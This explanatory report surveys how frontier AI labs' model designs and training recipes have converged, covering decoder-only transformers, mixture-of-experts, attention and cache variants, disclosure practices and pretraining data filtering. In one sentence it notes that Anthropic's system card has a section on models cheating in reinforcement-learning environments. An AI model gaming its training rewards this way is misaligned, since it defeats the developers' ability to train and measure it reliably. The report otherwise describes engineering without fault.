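# Convergence of Architectures and Training Recipes Across Frontier AI Labs

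## The common recipe for a frontier language model

A large language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that have been trained much further. A handful of companies, called frontier labs, train models at or near the highest capability of the day. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and in China DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Each lab chooses the structure of the network, the training text, the training schedule, the rule that adjusts the network as it learns, and the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. These choices make up the model's recipe. As far as outsiders can tell, the labs' recipes have become much more alike, which people in the field call convergence. How similar they are is hard to establish, partly because "convergence" covers several different claims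 and partly because the makers of the strongest models publish little.

### From a sentence to a prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single characters. A tokenizer, which the lab fixes before training, splits the text into these tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters.

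Training adjusts the parameters so that the text that really came next gets more probability. The usual measure of error over a text of T tokens is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability that the model gave it after the tokens before it. If the true next token had a probability of 0.5, it adds 0.69 to the sum (using natural logarithms); at 0.05 it adds 3.0. For each parameter the training software works out how steeply L would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. These slopes together form the gradient, which points in the direction in which L rises fastest. Training therefore moves the parameters roughly the opposite way, and the optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into actual changes.

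Nearly all of these networks are decoder-only transformers. They keep the decoder, the backward-looking half of the original transformer, and drop the encoder, which read the entire input at once. Given the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet", the network first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks with the same general layout. In each block, the attention part compares every position with the positions before it and copies information from those that match, so the vector at "cabinet" can come to carry the fact that the subject, "keys", is plural. (Labs use different methods to reduce the computation attention needs, but they all use attention.) The feed-forward part then transforms each vector separately. After the last block, the network turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary,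 and the scores into probabilities. A well-trained model will give "are" a much higher probability than "is". The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again for the next one.

Many recent models replace the single feed-forward part with a mixture of experts (MoE), a layer that holds many feed-forward blocks and runs only a few for each token. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (Raschka, 2025) describes DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 with 61 transformer blocks. Each of its MoE layers has 256 experts. A small router picks eight of them for each token, and one shared expert always runs, so each token uses 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. The same architecture can also process images and audio. *Gemma 4 31B*, the download page for a family of small Google models, describes a 12-billion-parameter version that feeds raw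 image patches and audio waveforms directly into one decoder-only transformer, with no separate network to process them first.

### The order of training

A training run starts from random parameter values and goes through its data in a random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds therefore produce models with different parameters.

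Pretraining comes first and is usually the largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token over a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that that model's training text totals more than 10 trillion tokens across all stages. After pretraining alone, a model continues documents well but answers questions unreliably, because a question in a document can plausibly be followed by more questions.

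Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still predicts tokens, but over example conversations that show good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) follows. People compare pairs of answers, the lab trains a reward model to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether an answer is right, for instance by running the code or comparing a number with the known solution. Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, points out that fine-tuning and RLHF depend on expensive written answers and preference labels, while a checking program supplies as many labels as the lab can pay to compute. Many labs also add "mid-training", a further round of next-token prediction on specialised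 or machine-written text, between pretraining and post-training.

This order settled over about nine years. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and by 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 had the decoder-only form that DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 4 still use, with changes that Raschka calls minor refinements. RLHF reached the public with ChatGPT in 2022. In Raschka's year-by-year account, inexpensive methods for fine-tuning small models dominated 2023, and in 2024 the major labs turned to synthetic data and better data mixes. OpenAI's o1, released late that year, wrote out its reasoning before answering. DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025 with open weights and a published account of its reinforcement learning, after which, Raschka writes, essentially every major developer released a reasoning variant. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described reinforcement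 learning as how the company's reasoning models learn to reason. Raschka's chronology is one practitioner's summary and follows release dates, so it doesn't show when a lab first had a technique working in private. That gap may matter, as o1 suggests.

### Three senses of convergence

The claim that the labs have converged may mean that their networks have the same design, or that they train those networks in the same stages, in the same order, on similar data. It may also mean that the finished models behave alike, giving the same answers, refusing the same requests and making the same mistakes. People easily confuse these claims, but none of them implies the next.

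Models with similar designs can be trained differently, because a transformer's structure determines only which calculations the network performs. The parameter values, which determine the results, come from the data and the training. For example, Raschka finds Llama 4 Maverick very similar to DeepSeek V3 overall, with differences in the attention mechanism and in the number and size of the experts. This similarity does not show what text Meta used or what its post-training rewarded. Raschka also warns that datasets and training techniques vary widely between models and often go undocumented.

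Labs that follow the same training procedure can still produce models that behave differently, because they can train toward different goals at the same stage. In post-training, Anthropic trains its models to follow the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution, while OpenAI trains its models to follow its own policies, though both may use the same algorithms. Even models with identical weights can behave differently in use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two share the same weights, but Fable has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos may therefore answer a biology question that Fable's safeguards block.

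Benchmark scores are poor evidence of how similar two models are. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* compares Google's Gemma 4 31B with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. On GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, their makers report scores of 84.3% and 85.5%, so Gemma misses 15.7% of the questions and Qwen 14.5%. Both models would miss about 2.3% of the questions if their errors were independent, and 14.5% if Qwen missed only questions that Gemma also missed. The scores are compatible with either case, but the size of the overlap matters to anyone who wants one model to catch the other's errors.

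Benchmark scores also don't show which part of a recipe produced an improvement. Gemma 4 31B scored 84.3% on that test, against 42.4% for the earlier Gemma 3 27B, and the score on a coding benchmark rose from 29.1 to 80.0. But the older model ran without a reasoning mode, which the newer one has, and Raschka notes that the comparison does not separate the effects of architecture, data, pretraining and post-training. Different designs can also perform similarly. Raschka reports that LLaDA 2.0, a 100-billion-parameter text diffusion model, is on par with Alibaba's Qwen3 30B. A diffusion model refines many positions of a text in parallel, while a decoder-only transformer writes one token at a time.

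### What outsiders can see

How much anyone can check about a model depends on how the lab releases it. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters. These come with a configuration file that software needs to run the model, so the file has to be correct about details such as the number of layers, the type of attention and the number of experts. The file sometimes includes details that the documentation omits. Mistral's earlier models limited attention to a sliding window of nearby tokens. Raschka infers from a single setting in the configuration file of Mistral Small 3.1, "sliding_window": null, that this model dropped the limit. The model card does not mention the change.

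A model's configuration file describes its architecture but not its training data or rewards. Technical reports provide some of this information, but each lab decides how much to disclose. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI is unusual in releasing the training data and code for its OLMo models. Raschka notes that these models do not top any leaderboard.

A closed model is one its maker offers only as a service. Claude, GPT and Gemini are closed, and their makers disclose very different amounts about them.

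Google DeepMind says the most about design. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that the model is a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer, which Google trained on its own chips with its own software. For post-training, the card lists instruction-tuning data, human-preference data and reinforcement learning that draws on problem-solving and theorem-proving data. This broadly confirms the standard order of stages. The card doesn't give the parameter count, the number of experts or the proportions of the data. It also describes an older generation, since the company's index, *Model cards*, lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon with an update in October 2026.

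Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, runs to more than 200 pages, nearly all about capabilities and safety tests. It covers training in less than a page and has no section on architecture. It describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, and says that "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" followed pretraining. It also says that crowd workers help through "preference selection", which is consistent with RLHF, and a section on cheating in reinforcement-learning environments shows that Anthropic evidently trains in them. When the previous pair of models came out in June 2026, *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed their parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics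 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, reports that Anthropic stopped giving certain details about contaminated training data.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has two short paragraphs on data and training, which describe the data as diverse and filtered and explain that the company's models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. Neither paragraph mentions the network's design. There are only rumors about the model's size, as there were in 2025 about GPT-4.5, which Raschka could describe only as reportedly much larger than GPT-4.

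OpenAI has disclosed more about its training data because Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template. OpenAI's summary for Astra lists sources including Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), the company's own crawler, partners, and conversations from ChatGPT and Codex users who have not opted out. It also lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as generators of synthetic data, alongside unnamed "internal and third-party models". Training on text from another company's model can contribute to convergence by transferring some of that model's characteristics. The summary does not identify the developers of the unnamed models or how much text those models generated.

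The law limits how useful these summaries are. Their purpose is to let people exercise their rights, especially copyright and data protection (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). The template therefore asks about sources and filtering, and OpenAI's completed form has no heading for architecture, optimizer or parameter count. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the result a "common minimal baseline". When enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab, a Dublin research group, counted 39 published summaries and thought that 20 more were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The group's grades for transparency were mostly C. Most providers named Common Crawl without saying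 which of its dated versions they used, and none listed the websites they crawl. MiniMax was the only Chinese company that had published a summary.

The evidence is therefore uneven. Chinese labs often show their designs but seldom document their data in this form, while the American closed labs have begun to describe their data in broad categories but, apart from Google, do not describe their designs at all. Configuration files for the open models and Google's statement about Gemini support Raschka's claim that state-of-the-art models still use the decoder-style transformer, but for Claude and GPT the claim is an inference. The inference is reasonable because engineers keep moving between these companies and a radically different network would be hard to keep secret for years, but it is less certain than the same claim about DeepSeek or Qwen. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and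 colleagues, 2026) describes Google's dense and MoE designs of 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, but nobody outside Google can say how much of this carries over to the closed Gemini models, whose sizes are unknown.

Even on the strongest reading of the evidence for convergence, labs still differ in the exact mix of data, the tokenizer, the tasks and raters behind the rewards, the written policies, and the random seed, which differs even between two runs at the same company. Some of these differences may have little effect on a model's errors, so that models with different histories still fail on the same questions. Others may be enough to make two models' errors less correlated. Which differences have that effect?

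## Architecture: what published designs share and where they differ

Open-weight models come with configuration files, so outsiders can check their architecture more exactly than any other part of the recipe. Raschka's website *LLM Architecture Gallery* gives each model a diagram and a short fact sheet with its size, attention type and mix of layers. By December 2026 it had 138 entries, which Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* sorts by attention type. The sample is slightly skewed because it includes small models that run on a phone, and because four entries (Kimi K2, K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code) describe nearly the same text network. The counts therefore show how often a part appears in published models, not how many teams chose it.

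### One layer of the common design

Each block of the network receives one vector per token and adds two updates to it. Attention computes the first from the tokens so far, and the feed-forward network computes the second. Engineers call the running total the residual stream. Almost every step has changed since GPT-2, mostly to save memory or keep training stable.

Before computing an update, the block rescales the vector, since numbers that grow or shrink a little in every layer would be useless after sixty layers. GPT-2's method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. Its replacement, RMSNorm, leaves out the subtraction and the shift:

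RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ xᵢ / √((1/d) Σⱼ xⱼ²),

where d is the number of entries and gᵢ is a learned scale. This takes fewer parameters and less work, and Raschka finds it in Llama, Gemma and most other current models. Labs agree less about where to put it. GPT-2 normalizes before each update, which gives better-behaved gradients at the start of training. OLMo 2 normalizes afterwards, and Gemma 3 does both. The Allen Institute published evidence that OLMo 2's arrangement steadies training, but the same experiment also added a normalization of the queries and keys inside attention, so nobody can tell from it how much the placement contributed.

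Attention multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The output for the token at position t is

oₜ = Σₛ aₜₛ vₛ, with aₜₛ = exp(qₜ·kₛ/√dₖ) / Σᵣ exp(qₜ·kᵣ/√dₖ),

where s and r run over all positions up to t, and dₖ is the length of a key. The dot product qₜ·kₛ is large when query and key point the same way. The exponentials (the operation called softmax) turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, so three positions with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dividing by √dₖ keeps long vectors from producing such large scores that one position takes all the weight. A layer runs many of these calculations side by side, each with its own matrices, and each is called a head.

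Attention's weighted sum would be the same if the earlier tokens were shuffled, so the network needs another source of information about order. GPT-2 had a learned vector for each of 1,024 positions and added it to the token's vector before the first block. Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) instead encode position during attention. The network splits every query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair has its own speed of rotation, θ. A query at position t turns by tθ and a key at position s by sθ, so position affects their dot product only through the difference, (t − s)θ. A token five places back therefore has the same relative rotation whether the query is at position 10 or 100,000, and there is no table of learned positions to limit the sequence length.

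RoPE became the standard position embedding, but several 2026 designs use less of it. Meta's Muse Spark Open and Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1 apply it only in the layers that attend to nearby tokens. Kimi K3 has no position embedding in its full-attention layers, and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling uses a learned bias for the relative distance between tokens.

Grouped-query attention (GQA) shrinks the key-value cache, where the serving software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens during generation so that it doesn't recompute them at every step. In the older multi-head design every head has its own keys and values, while in GQA several query heads share one set, so a layer with 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads needs a quarter of the cache. Raschka reads the experiments in the original GQA paper and in Meta's Llama 2 paper as showing about the same quality as multi-head attention.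 In his gallery, 96 of the 138 cards have some form of GQA, and only four keep classic multi-head attention as their main mechanism.

The feed-forward part has changed too. GPT-2 multiplied the vector by one matrix, applied a smooth curve called GELU to each entry, and multiplied by a second matrix. SwiGLU uses three matrices:

FFN(x) = W₃( swish(W₁x) ⊙ W₂x ), where swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. One product thus acts as a gate on the other, so that the layer can pass an entry on for some inputs and suppress it for others. Not everyone has settled on it. Google's smallest Gemma 4 models use GELU, and DeepSeek's engineers, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), ask for a cheaper function to replace SwiGLU because its exponentials and divisions hold up the chip.

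In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router first computes a score for every expert from the token's vector. The layer's output is

y = E₀(x) + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the k experts with the highest scores,

where E₀ is the shared expert (some models have none) and gᵢ is a weight that comes from expert i's score. The total number of parameters, and with it the amount of knowledge the model can store, may then grow much faster than the work per token. A router left to itself tends to send most tokens to a few favourites, and the other experts learn little. DeepSeek's remedy is a correction for each expert, which the training software adjusts after every step according to how many tokens the expert received. The correction affects which experts run but not how much weight their outputs get. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company now keeps separate corrections for text and image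 tokens, because a balanced total can hide an imbalance within either kind.

### The key-value cache under two designs

GQA and its alternatives differ most visibly in memory use. Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model, stores one short vector per token and layer in place of the keys and values. It recovers the full-sized keys and values through an extra multiplication by learned matrices. In DeepSeek's V2 experiments, GQA did somewhat worse than multi-head attention and MLA slightly better, which Raschka thinks is why DeepSeek chose MLA. Those results conflict with the GQA and Llama 2 papers on whether sharing keys reduces quality. The gallery has 36 cards with MLA or a close variant.

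The saving follows from a few numbers that configuration files contain. IBM's Granite 4.1 30B is a plain GQA model with 64 layers. Its vectors have 4,096 entries and it has 32 query heads, so each head works with 4,096 / 32 = 128 numbers. It has 8 key-value heads. For every token, each layer stores a key and a value for each of those heads, at two bytes per number:

64 layers × 2 × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 262,144 bytes, or 256 KiB.

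Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has a scaled-up version of DeepSeek V3's network, uses MLA in all of its 61 layers. Each layer stores a compressed vector of 512 numbers and a separate key of 64 numbers for the rotary position:

61 layers × (512 + 64) numbers × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes, or 68.6 KiB.

Both results match the gallery's figures. For a text of 131,072 tokens, the longest that Granite accepts, the cache takes 32 GiB in Granite and would take about 8.6 GiB in Kimi, although Kimi has more than thirty times as many parameters. With ordinary multi-head attention, Granite would need 128 GiB for the same text.

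### Attending to fewer tokens

With a smaller cache, a model still compares each new token with everything before it. The simplest way to limit that work is a sliding window, in which a layer attends only to the most recent tokens. OLMo 3 puts three such layers, with a window of 4,096 tokens, before each layer that attends to the full text. At position 131,072, a windowed layer makes 1/32 as many comparisons as a full layer. Information from further back has to come through the full layers. Google's Gemma 2 alternated windowed and full layers. Gemma 3 used five windowed layers for each full one and cut the window from 4,096 to 1,024 tokens, with little loss of quality in Google's tests. The gallery lists 46 models that use some such pattern.

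Attention windows also save memory, and the gallery's cache figures understate the savings. The gallery lists 248 KiB per token for Muse Spark Open, which is exactly 4 KiB for each of its 62 layers. But 46 of those layers have a window, and their cache stops growing once the window is full. If every layer stores the same amount per token, the total cache then grows by only 64 KiB per token.

A fixed window discards distant tokens whether or not they matter. Learned sparse attention lets the network choose which to read. DeepSeek V3.2 looks much like V3 except for this one change, as Raschka's *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* points out. A small component called an indexer gives every earlier position s a rough score for the current token t,

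Iₜₛ = Σₕ wₜₕ · max(0, qₜₕ · kₛ),

where the sum runs over the indexer's own heads, with short keys that are cheap to compare. The layer then applies ordinary attention to the k positions with the highest scores. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and the French company Mistral's Large 4, both from autumn 2026, select up to 2,048 positions, or one in 512 when the text is a million tokens long.

However, the indexer has to score all million positions, and the model has to keep all of them in memory in case they are selected. Sparse selection can even enlarge the cache. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further and converting its 24 full-attention layers to sparse ones, and the gallery's estimate of the cache rose from 27 to 33 KiB per token. The increase is exactly the size of the indexer keys, since each converted layer stores a key of 128 numbers for every token.

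DeepSeek V4, from April 2026, also reduces memory use by merging neighbouring tokens. Some of its layers average the cache entries of each short run of tokens into one, with learned weights, and then attend to a selection of the merged entries. Others merge far longer runs and attend to all the merged entries. In the smaller version, V4-Flash, 21 layers select the top 512 entries and 20 use a cache 128 times shorter than the text, or about 8,000 entries for a million tokens, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). A token can't attend to the merged block that contains it without also seeing later tokens, so each layer also keeps a short sliding window of unmerged entries.

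DeepSeek reports that at a million tokens, V4-Pro's cache is about 2% of the size a GQA model with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers would need. Granite uses the same GQA arrangement, which takes 4 KiB per token per layer. DeepSeek has reason to choose a flattering baseline, but this one is common. V4-Pro also needs only a tenth of the cache of V3.2, which already used MLA.

Most large Chinese developers now use some version of learned selection. DeepSeek's version appears in fourteen model cards, and Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Meituan have written their own. MiniMax's M2.5, from February 2026, used plain GQA in every layer, with no sliding window. Its M3, from June, used sparse attention in 57 of 60 layers, and M3.1-Flash, from October, used it in all of them.

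DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, divides the decoder-only transformer into two halves. DeepSeek calls the lower 20 layers a causal encoder and the upper 20 a decoder. For attention to distant text, the upper layers compute their keys and values from the encoder's final output instead of their own hidden states. Most tokens can therefore skip the upper half while the model is reading a prompt, which nearly halves the work. Unlike the encoder in the original 2017 transformer, which read the whole input in both directions, both halves look only backward, and the model still predicts one token at a time. V4.1-Flash also shares cache entries between layers and stores most of them with 4 bits per number. The part of the cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, which DeepSeek says is 437 times less than in its first model. The gallery lists 3.1 KiB because it assumes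 16 bits per number for every model.

### Layers with a fixed-size memory

All of these designs keep some record of each earlier token or group of tokens. Linear attention doesn't. Without the softmax, the layer can add up everything it has read in one matrix S, whose size never changes, and then read from it with a query:

S ← S + v kᵀ, output = S q.

The trouble is that the layer can't overwrite anything. Suppose it stores the value 3 under some key of length 1 and later stores 5 under the same key. A query with that key now returns 8. The delta rule corrects this by first looking up what the matrix holds under the key and storing only the difference:

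S ← S + β (v − S k) kᵀ.

With β = 1 the query returns 5. A second learned number, α, multiplies the old matrix by a factor below 1 before each update so that old content fades. A layer with both α and β is a Gated DeltaNet layer. SemiAnalysis (2026) traces the development from linear attention through Gated DeltaNet to Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that each channel in Kimi Delta Attention can fade at its own rate. Mamba, which NVIDIA uses in its Nemotron models, belongs to a related family called state-space models. It also carries a fixed-size state forward, but updates it with a learned filter.

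A matrix of fixed size can't hold an exact copy of a million tokens, so these layers retrieve particular items less precisely than full attention does. Nearly all developers therefore combine the two kinds of layer. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from February 2026, has 45 Gated DeltaNet layers and 15 full-attention layers. Only the full-attention layers add to the cache, and they take 30 KiB per token, compared with 120 KiB if all 60 layers used full attention. Kimi K3 has 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of latent attention. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 48 Mamba layers and 12 of GQA. The gallery has 23 cards with linear-attention hybrids and 9 with Mamba or a similar recurrent layer.

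Sources that use the same configuration file may still differ in detail. For Kimi K3, *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives 22.9 GiB of cache per million tokens, or 24 KiB per token, while the gallery gives 27 KiB. The first figure is based on 512 numbers per token in each of the 24 latent layers. The second matches 576, as in Kimi K2.5, and may include a rotary key that K3 doesn't need because it has no position embeddings.

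### Active parameters and connections between layers

Mixture-of-experts models vary widely in the share of their parameters that run for each token. Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* covers 75 of these models up to October 2026, with shares ranging from 2.9% in DeepSeek V4.1-Flash to 20.8% in a small coding model from the software company JetBrains. Smaller models tend to have larger shares. The share also differs from the proportion of experts that run, because attention, the shared experts and other parts run for every token. Kimi K3, for example, selects 16 of 896 experts, or 1.8%, but uses 3.7% of its parameters.

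The share of parameters active for each token has fallen in several model families. At DeepSeek it fell from 5.5% in V3 to 3.1% in V4-Pro, at Alibaba from 9.4% in the largest open Qwen3 to 4.3% in Qwen3.5, and at the Chinese company Z.ai from 9% in GLM-4.5 to 5.4% in GLM-5. eliebak's *MoE Model Sparsity*, a chart based on configuration files and technical reports, shows the same trend. Moonshot is an exception, as its share rose slightly from Kimi K2 (3.2%) to K3.

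Raschka's figures for seven open-weight models of 2026 show how far the designs now spread:

| Model | Attention and recurrent layers | Active parameters | Cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 62 GQA | 4.3% | 248 KiB |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 45 Gated DeltaNet, 15 full attention | 4.3% | 30 KiB |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 61 with merged entries | 3.1% | 9.6 KiB |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 48 Mamba, 12 GQA | 10% | 12 KiB |
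| Muse Spark Open | 46 sliding-window, 16 full GQA | 5.1% | 248 KiB until the windows fill |
| Mistral Large 4 | 72 latent attention with learned selection | 5.2% | 80.8 KiB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 Kimi Delta Attention, 24 latent attention with learned selection | 3.7% | 33 KiB |

The cache sizes differ by a factor of about 26, even though the models have broadly similar tasks and all but MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3.5 are meant for texts of around a million tokens. The shares of active parameters differ much less.

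The newest changes are to the residual stream, which had stayed almost the same since 2017. DeepSeek V4 replaces the single stream with several parallel ones. At each layer, a small matrix mixes the streams, and the layer's output is added to the result. Earlier versions often became numerically unstable in deep networks. DeepSeek requires the matrix's entries to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1, so mixing can't amplify the signal however many layers there are. In Moonshot's Kimi K3, later layers instead use attention to pick out the outputs of earlier groups of layers, whereas the usual design adds all the outputs together.

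In its K3 announcement, Moonshot reports a total improvement in scaling efficiency of about 2.5 times over K2 (Kimi, 2026). That figure includes gains from better data and training as well as architecture. A few designs save parameters by reusing layers. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5.4, from November 2026, runs the middle 28 of its 78 layers twice.

### What the closed labs' open models reveal

OpenAI and Anthropic publish no designs for their closed models, but OpenAI has released the weights of two smaller models. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, came out in August 2025 with 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion (4.4%) run for each token. The smaller model runs 17.1% of its 21 billion parameters for each token. gpt-oss-120b alternates sliding-window layers with full-attention layers, and both use grouped-query attention (GQA). Raschka finds the same components in the other labs' models.

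gpt-oss may not be a small GPT-5, because OpenAI had good reason to build an open model from techniques that were already public and keep anything better for itself. Still, the release wasn't wholly generic. DeepSeek V4 has an adjustable term in the denominator of the attention weights, which lets a head give every token almost no weight, and DeepSeek cites a 2025 OpenAI publication for this technique.

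Other companies that also sell closed models have released open ones that look similar. Google's Gemma 4, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Amazon's Ergo all combine GQA with sliding windows, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have moved to latent attention, learned selection or linear layers. If the American companies' open models resemble their internal ones, the closed frontier may be more conservative about attention than the best Chinese open models. It's equally possible that those companies keep their more unusual attention designs for their closed models, and outsiders can't tell which is true from the files.

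### Refinement or departure

Raschka, comparing GPT-2 with the models of 2024 and 2025, asked whether developers were "simply polishing the same architectural foundations". Much of the evidence suggests they were. DeepSeek's engineers write that V4 keeps the transformer architecture, despite the changes to its attention. Every large model in the gallery still has a residual stream and alternates layers that combine information across tokens with layers that process each token separately. The only model there without self-attention is xLSTM 7B, a small recurrent model. Most of the new parts use less compute or memory to get nearly the same result as the parts they replace, and developers test them for this.

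Hybrid attention fits this account less well. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) treats the gates that Qwen3.5 adds to full attention as stability tweaks but calls Gated DeltaNet "a more significant change", since it replaces the attention calculation itself. The change also affects serving software. With an ordinary cache, the software can reuse the beginning of a conversation by cutting the cache off at any point. Gated DeltaNet instead keeps a fixed-size state that blends together all the tokens so far, so the software can return to an earlier point only if it saved a copy of the state there. Moonshot had to write new caching code for vLLM, a widely used serving program, before others could run K3 efficiently.

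Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call hybrids "a mainstream design choice" in *ArchSpace*, a public platform for testing design ideas. But the two baselines they chose differ a great deal. Qwen3.5 replaces three out of four attention layers with recurrent ones, while OLMo 3 only shortens the reach of three out of four and still computes a softmax over individual tokens in every layer. If the term covers only models that, like Qwen3.5, drop that softmax in some layers, hybrids account for 31 of the gallery's 138 cards, a large minority.

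Labs that have moved away from full attention have tended to replace a similar share of their layers with linear ones. Qwen3.5, Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash and Solar Open 2, from the Korean company Upstage, all keep about one full or sparse attention layer in four. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* finds a median of one in four across seven hybrids from 2026, though that is a small sample. Ling 3.1 Flash, released in October by the Chinese group InclusionAI, keeps one in eight, and DeepSeek has so far used no linear layers in its main models. The strongest open-weight models therefore use at least two methods to reduce the computation that long texts require, linear layers and learned selection, and there's no sign yet that one is displacing the other. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses both, with learned selection in the attention layers of a linear hybrid.

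### Identical designs, different models

All of this evidence concerns individual components. Raschka says his diagrams leave out many training details, and the companies' own reports don't fill all the gaps. Wang and colleagues complain that developers seldom document which ideas they tried and abandoned, or why. A feature missing from a published design might have failed in testing, or the developers might never have tried it.

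A design document shows only part of how two models are related. Kimi K2.6 has the same text network as K2.5, and GLM-5.1 has the same backbone as GLM-5. In both cases the later training changed, and a configuration file would show little of that change. Kimi K3.1 Pro's card lists a different attention type from K3's, but the model inherits K3's trained weights and may well behave more like K3 than an unrelated model with K3's design would.

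The clearest case of a shared design is Soofi S, a German-English model from July 2026. Its developers used the design of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano unchanged and trained it from scratch on 26.68 trillion tokens they chose themselves. Both models have 6 attention layers, 23 Mamba layers and 23 mixture-of-experts layers, and use about 10% of their parameters for each token. These figures don't measure how often the two models would give the same answer, or make the same mistake, on a question in German.

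## Pretraining reports: data, optimizers and schedules

Configuration files don't record how a developer trained a model, so the evidence on data, optimizers and schedules comes mainly from technical reports. The Allen Institute, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai describe their runs in varying detail.

A pretraining run takes several hundred thousand steps, each of which adjusts the model's parameters using one batch of text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports training on 45 trillion tokens in batches of 100.6 million, or about 447,000 steps.

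### Building the corpus

Much of the text in every documented corpus comes from the public web. Developers first strip menus and layout from the pages. For its first open corpus, described in *Dolma* (2024), the Allen Institute then kept only English text and added scientific papers, code, Wikipedia and public-domain books.

Developers then filter for quality. They train a small classifier to score pages, and either keep only the high-scoring pages or sample them more often. *GLM-5* (Z.ai, 2026) describes a classifier in the style of DCLM, an open research project on training data. The classifier takes sentence embeddings as input, which are vectors that summarise a sentence's meaning. A second classifier, trained on Wikipedia entries and labels from a language model, finds pages with rare factual knowledge in medium-quality text.

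A filter selects training text according to its developer's idea of quality, which is often based on benchmarks. *OLMoE* (2024), an Allen Institute paper, explains that the DCLM project arrived at its dataset through experiments aimed at MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects, and a few other tests. Labs that tune their filters on the same benchmarks may therefore end up with similar text even if they never share data.

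Developers also remove duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find because they produce identical hashes (short codes computed from the text). For near-copies, a common method compares the sets of short phrases in two documents. If two versions of a news story share 90 of the 110 different phrases that occur in either, their similarity is 90/110, or 0.82, and the software keeps only one if the threshold is 0.8. After this kind of fuzzy matching, Z.ai had 28% more unique code tokens from new snapshots of code-hosting sites and more web pages that contain code. It also repaired mislabelled files from Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, and trained classifiers for less common programming languages such as Scala and Lua.

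The labs differ most over model-written text. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) argues that good human text is becoming scarce and adds synthetic data to get more out of what there is. DeepSeek removes the output of weaker models and poor machine translation from its corpus. It calls such text "implicit duplication", because it mostly rewords what the corpus already contains, and warns that it may do harm over a long training run. The two policies are compatible, since a lab can delete the machine-written text it finds on the web and still generate its own. DeepSeek says it is exploring ways to generate synthetic data in future.

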